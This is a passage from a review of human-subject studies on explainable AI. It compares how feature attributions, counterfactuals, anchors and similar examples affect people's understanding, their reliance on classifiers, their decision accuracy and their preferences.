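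Some of this may reflect how people answer quizzes. Someone who never chose "cannot infer" and guessed between true and false would get half of the first statements right and none of the second. The scores for counterfactuals and for the classifier itself are hardly better than half on the first statement, so people may not have understood those explanations at all. The bar chart described the whole classifier, so the results don't transfer directly to weights for one prediction.

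Xuan and colleagues tested whether people mistakenly assume that the columns changed in a counterfactual are the most important ones. The running example, "The food was not bad, in fact good", shows why this assumption is wrong. The counterfactual deletes "good" and "not" but keeps "bad", which has the same role in the rule as "not".

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes addressing this problem by pairing explanations so that the second corrects a likely misreading of the first. It also sets out ways to measure whether a pair is coherent and avoids repetition. Adding more explanations isn't enough by itself, since Hase and Bansal's composite showed four at once with no clear benefit on text or tables, but they hadn't chosen those four to correct each other. For the review above, a useful pair might be the anchor {good} and the counterfactual that deletes both "good"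 and "not", because the second shows that removing "good" alone may not change the label.

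## Which units help people make decisions, and which they prefer

A person who can predict a classifier's output may still not know when to accept it. The three-word classifier labels "The food was bad, not good" as positive, and someone using it to sort reviews should overrule that label. An explanation that highlights "good" might either help them notice the mistake or persuade them that the label is right.

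Researchers measure the accuracy of people's final decisions, whether people rely suitably on the classifier's predictions, and how much they like the explanation. These outcomes need not change together. Suitable reliance means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance but only eight that measured under-reliance.

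For a choice between two classes, a simple formula connects accuracy with reliance:

accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here *a* is the share of predictions that are correct, *c* the share of correct predictions that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong ones they accept. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 8 points if the classifier is right 90% of the time, and stays the same if it is right half the time. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people tell good predictions from bad ones.

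### Early experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two columns or eight. A list of coefficients beside an apartment's details looks much like a chart of attributions, but the study didn't test local explanations of a classifier, because the model predicted a number and the coefficients described the whole model.

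People who saw the coefficients of the two-column model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-column model. On average, everyone would have done better by simply following the model.

Seeing the coefficients also made one serious mistake harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't. The gap almost disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the extra numbers had distracted them from the apartment itself.

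Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations in tasks where the AI system was more accurate than people. In such tasks, anything that makes people defer to the system will look helpful. In one study, people predicted incomes correctly 65% of the time alone and 73% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 75% of the time.

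Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which people and the classifier were about equally accurate. On beer reviews, the classifier was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the classifier's predictions and confidence scores reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlighted words reached 88%, which was not significantly different. The results were similar for book reviews, and for law school admission questions with written explanations.

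Explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate on the beer reviews and admission questions when the prediction was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people did 5% better with highlights when the classifier was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely less on the classifier.

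On the beer reviews, phrases that an expert had chosen did not significantly improve people's decisions. Even so, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with these phrases, compared with 57% when it came with only a confidence score.

A more recent study using tabular data had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a student would pass, using predictions from the language model GPT-4o. Written explanations didn't change people's accuracy, but there was evidence that they made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

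### Four units on the same loan applications

Few studies of decisions have compared more than two units. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications with 11 columns each and divided them into six groups of 48:

- no help from the classifier
- the classifier's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy
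- the same, plus the three most similar past applications
- the same, plus a bar chart of SHAP values
- the same, plus an anchor with its precision and coverage
- the same, plus three counterfactuals from DiCE

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it. The classifier, a random forest, was right about 83% of the time on held-out data. To study over-reliance, Cau and Spano chose eight applications of which it classified only five correctly.

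Cau and Spano expected the SHAP charts to produce the most accurate decisions. The charts raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.34 (p = .035), and counterfactuals raised them by 0.39 (p = .015). For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, these are increases to about 58% and 60%. Neither result met the threshold of .01 that they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The baseline also appears to be the group without any help, so these figures don't show that either explanation was better than the prediction alone.

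Cau and Spano nevertheless conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall. They rely partly on a later analysis that separated the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Counterfactuals had an effect of +0.87 (p = .0015) in that analysis, with an adjustment of −0.84 (p = .013) when the classifier was right. The natural reading is that counterfactuals helped by 0.87 when the classifier was wrong and by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. On that reading, someone who caught 23% of the wrong predictions without counterfactuals would catch about 42% with them.

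If this result is correct, it is more useful than a general rise in accuracy, because it means counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. But it comes from an unplanned analysis of 48 people and three wrong predictions. Cau and Spano also report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions, but that figure (+0.98) is again a difference between correct and wrong predictions. It is about what one would expect if people had only accepted fewer wrong predictions.

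Participants also rated how easy the explanations were to understand. They rated counterfactuals lowest, although only the difference from the SHAP charts was statistically significant. Counterfactuals may therefore have helped participants most despite being rated the hardest to understand.

The people who saw predictions did badly on the whole. These are the shares of predictions they accepted, averaged from Cau and Spano's results for each application:

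| Classifier's prediction | Number of applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% |

Participants accepted 77% of the classifier's wrong predictions and 69% of its correct ones. Their decisions were right 52% of the time, whereas accepting every prediction would have given 62.5%. The confidence scores probably contributed to this. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the classifier by about 3.4, but in this selection the classifier was right on only two of the four high-confidence applications, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

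### Why the studies disagree

Similar cases made no measurable difference in Cau and Spano's study, but they helped people make decisions in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes from tables and occupations from short biographies. Feature weights didn't improve their decisions and increased over-reliance. Similar cases reduced over-reliance, and people who saw them did better than people working alone or the classifier alone.

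Chen and colleagues showed participants both the classifier's prediction and the true answer for each similar case, while Cau and Spano showed only the prediction. If the classifier predicted that a nearly identical applicant would default, but that applicant repaid the loan, there is good reason to doubt its prediction that the current applicant will default. Without the true answers, three similar cases mostly show that the classifier is consistent. The participants also differed. Chen and colleagues had 26, a small number for comparing accuracy, and most of them had a lot of experience with machine learning.

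Feature weights show how a classifier decides, but a person can only spot an error by comparing this with how the decision ought to be made, which takes knowledge of the subject. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience with loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average, so many of them would not have known whether a large weight on a column was reasonable. Cau and Spano cite a study by Wang and Yin in which feature weights did best among people with some knowledge of the task. But knowledge isn't enough. Highlighted words drew Bansal and colleagues' participants towards wrong labels even on beer reviews, which nearly anyone can judge.

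The display may explain part of this. About 30% of the people who mentioned using the highlights on reviews said they used them to read faster, and a reader who skims from one highlighted word to the next can easily miss a negative ending. Whether people make their own estimate before seeing the model also matters. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had them do this for every price, those who were then shown the model's coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In Cau and Spano's study, however, the similar cases and the counterfactuals looked almost the same on screen, as three rows with the differing values highlighted, so the display can't easily explain why only the counterfactuals seemed to help.

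The same unit can have different effects depending on its form. In a study of house prices, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values let the AI make the estimate more often than people who saw no explanation. Single-point counterfactuals and feature scores made no significant difference, and the ranges made none when three of the ten columns were hidden. These results concern how often people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it at the right times.

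The classifier's error rate affects the results as the formula predicts. An explanation that raised the share of all predictions people accept by 10 percentage points would raise accuracy by 6.8 points on Bansal and colleagues' reviews, but by only 2.5 points on Cau and Spano's applications. People's beliefs about the error rate may also matter. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared feature importance, rules and counterfactuals, and found that all three improved performance more noticeably in the group with low perceived accuracy.

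The choice of comparison group makes these differences harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations against a demanding baseline, a prediction shown with a confidence score. An explanation can look much better when compared with no help at all, because the prediction that comes with it may account for the improvement.

### What people prefer

In the largest comparison of preferences, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), 455 people made 4,970 choices. For each choice, they saw an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and picked the explanation they thought was better. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. A method that people liked as much as the others would score about 50%.

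| Method | Images | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Anchors | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |

Two heatmap methods, which the study did not use on tweets, scored between 39% and 51%.

People strongly preferred examples for everything except text. The closest training examples for an image usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position, but those for a tweet could seem unrelated to it. The examples for a tweet about cooking with a stepfather were about jogging with a mother, shopping with a friend and a glee club party. LIME coloured the words of the tweet itself, and the colours mostly matched people's sense of which words were positive or negative. Bansal and colleagues had left out examples because readers have to work out how each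 one relates to the text.

The claim that examples suit everyone doesn't hold for text. Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't test it on tables, on the grounds that people usually use simpler models for tabular data. We can't assume that the preference for examples with images carries over to tables, since a person can see that two ships look alike but has to compare two loan applications column by column.

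These choices also show only which explanation people liked, not whether it was faithful to the network. The same is true of the experts' preference for segments drawn with CafGa and the high ratings for CIE's itemsets. In Hase and Bansal's study, ratings didn't predict whether people answered correctly.

### Choosing columns that people understand

An explanation of a table can fail because the reader doesn't know what a column means. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried to prevent this before training the classifier. They worked with two datasets, one for predicting whether a telephone customer will switch companies and one for predicting whether a person smokes:

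1. About 30 people rated how well they understood each column.
2. An algorithm ranked the columns by how useful they were for prediction and kept the top nine for the customers and the top eight for the smokers.
3. From these, Rossberg and colleagues chose the five columns that people understood best and trained a random forest on them.
4. For comparison, they trained another forest on the five most useful columns, however obscure.

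On the smoking data, this replaced two blood measurements, GTP and creatinine, with age and weight. The forests with understandable columns had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) as the others, with 75.3% against 75.4% on the customer data and 75.5% against 75.4% on the smoking data.

Written explanations then listed the columns for and against each prediction, based on SHAP values. Fifty-nine people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with understandable columns scored 1.03 points higher for predictions about customers and 0.08 points higher for predictions about smokers, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw both explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the one with understandable columns an estimated 65% of the time for customers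 and 72% for smokers.

The two results don't contradict each other, because a direct choice can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss. But nobody had to use the explanations to predict or decide anything. People can also understand what a column means without understanding why it helps predict the outcome. For example, both forests that predicted smoking used height, and few readers would know why height is evidence of smoking.

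The loss in accuracy also depends on the comparison. A classifier using the understandable columns was almost as accurate as one using five other columns, but less accurate than a random forest with all 24 columns, which had a balanced accuracy of about 83% on the smoking data. Most of the loss came from limiting the classifier to five columns, which Rossberg and colleagues did to keep the explanations short.

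### Pairing explanations to correct misreadings

Since each unit leaves something out, another approach is to show two together, so that each prevents a misreading of the other. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* gives the example of a patient at risk of a heart attack. Attributions show that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may think that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual shows that the prediction would change with slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise. The counterfactual alone might suggest that cholesterol doesn't matter, but the attributions show that it does.

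The paper proposes choosing an explanation Y to accompany X by its information gain,

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with X. Some overlap is desirable, because readers may struggle to connect two explanations that have nothing in common. The formula is more of a guideline than a procedure, since the paper suggests only rough ways to measure H, such as the number of columns in an explanation.

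It also treats rules and counterfactuals as largely redundant, but in the running example, the anchor {good} and the counterfactual that deletes both "good" and "not" give a reader different information.

A later study suggests that a second explanation often isn't enough. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of decisions on credit card limits. When an explanation didn't contain what people wanted to know, they often made an assumption about how the explanation worked and answered from that. For example, some took the shape of a column's curve as evidence of the column's importance. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes.

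Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when their question goes beyond the current explanation, explains why their conclusion doesn't follow, and then shows an explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for attributions and for curves of single columns. The study measured how well people understood the explanations, so it is still unknown whether the chatbot would also lead to better decisions.
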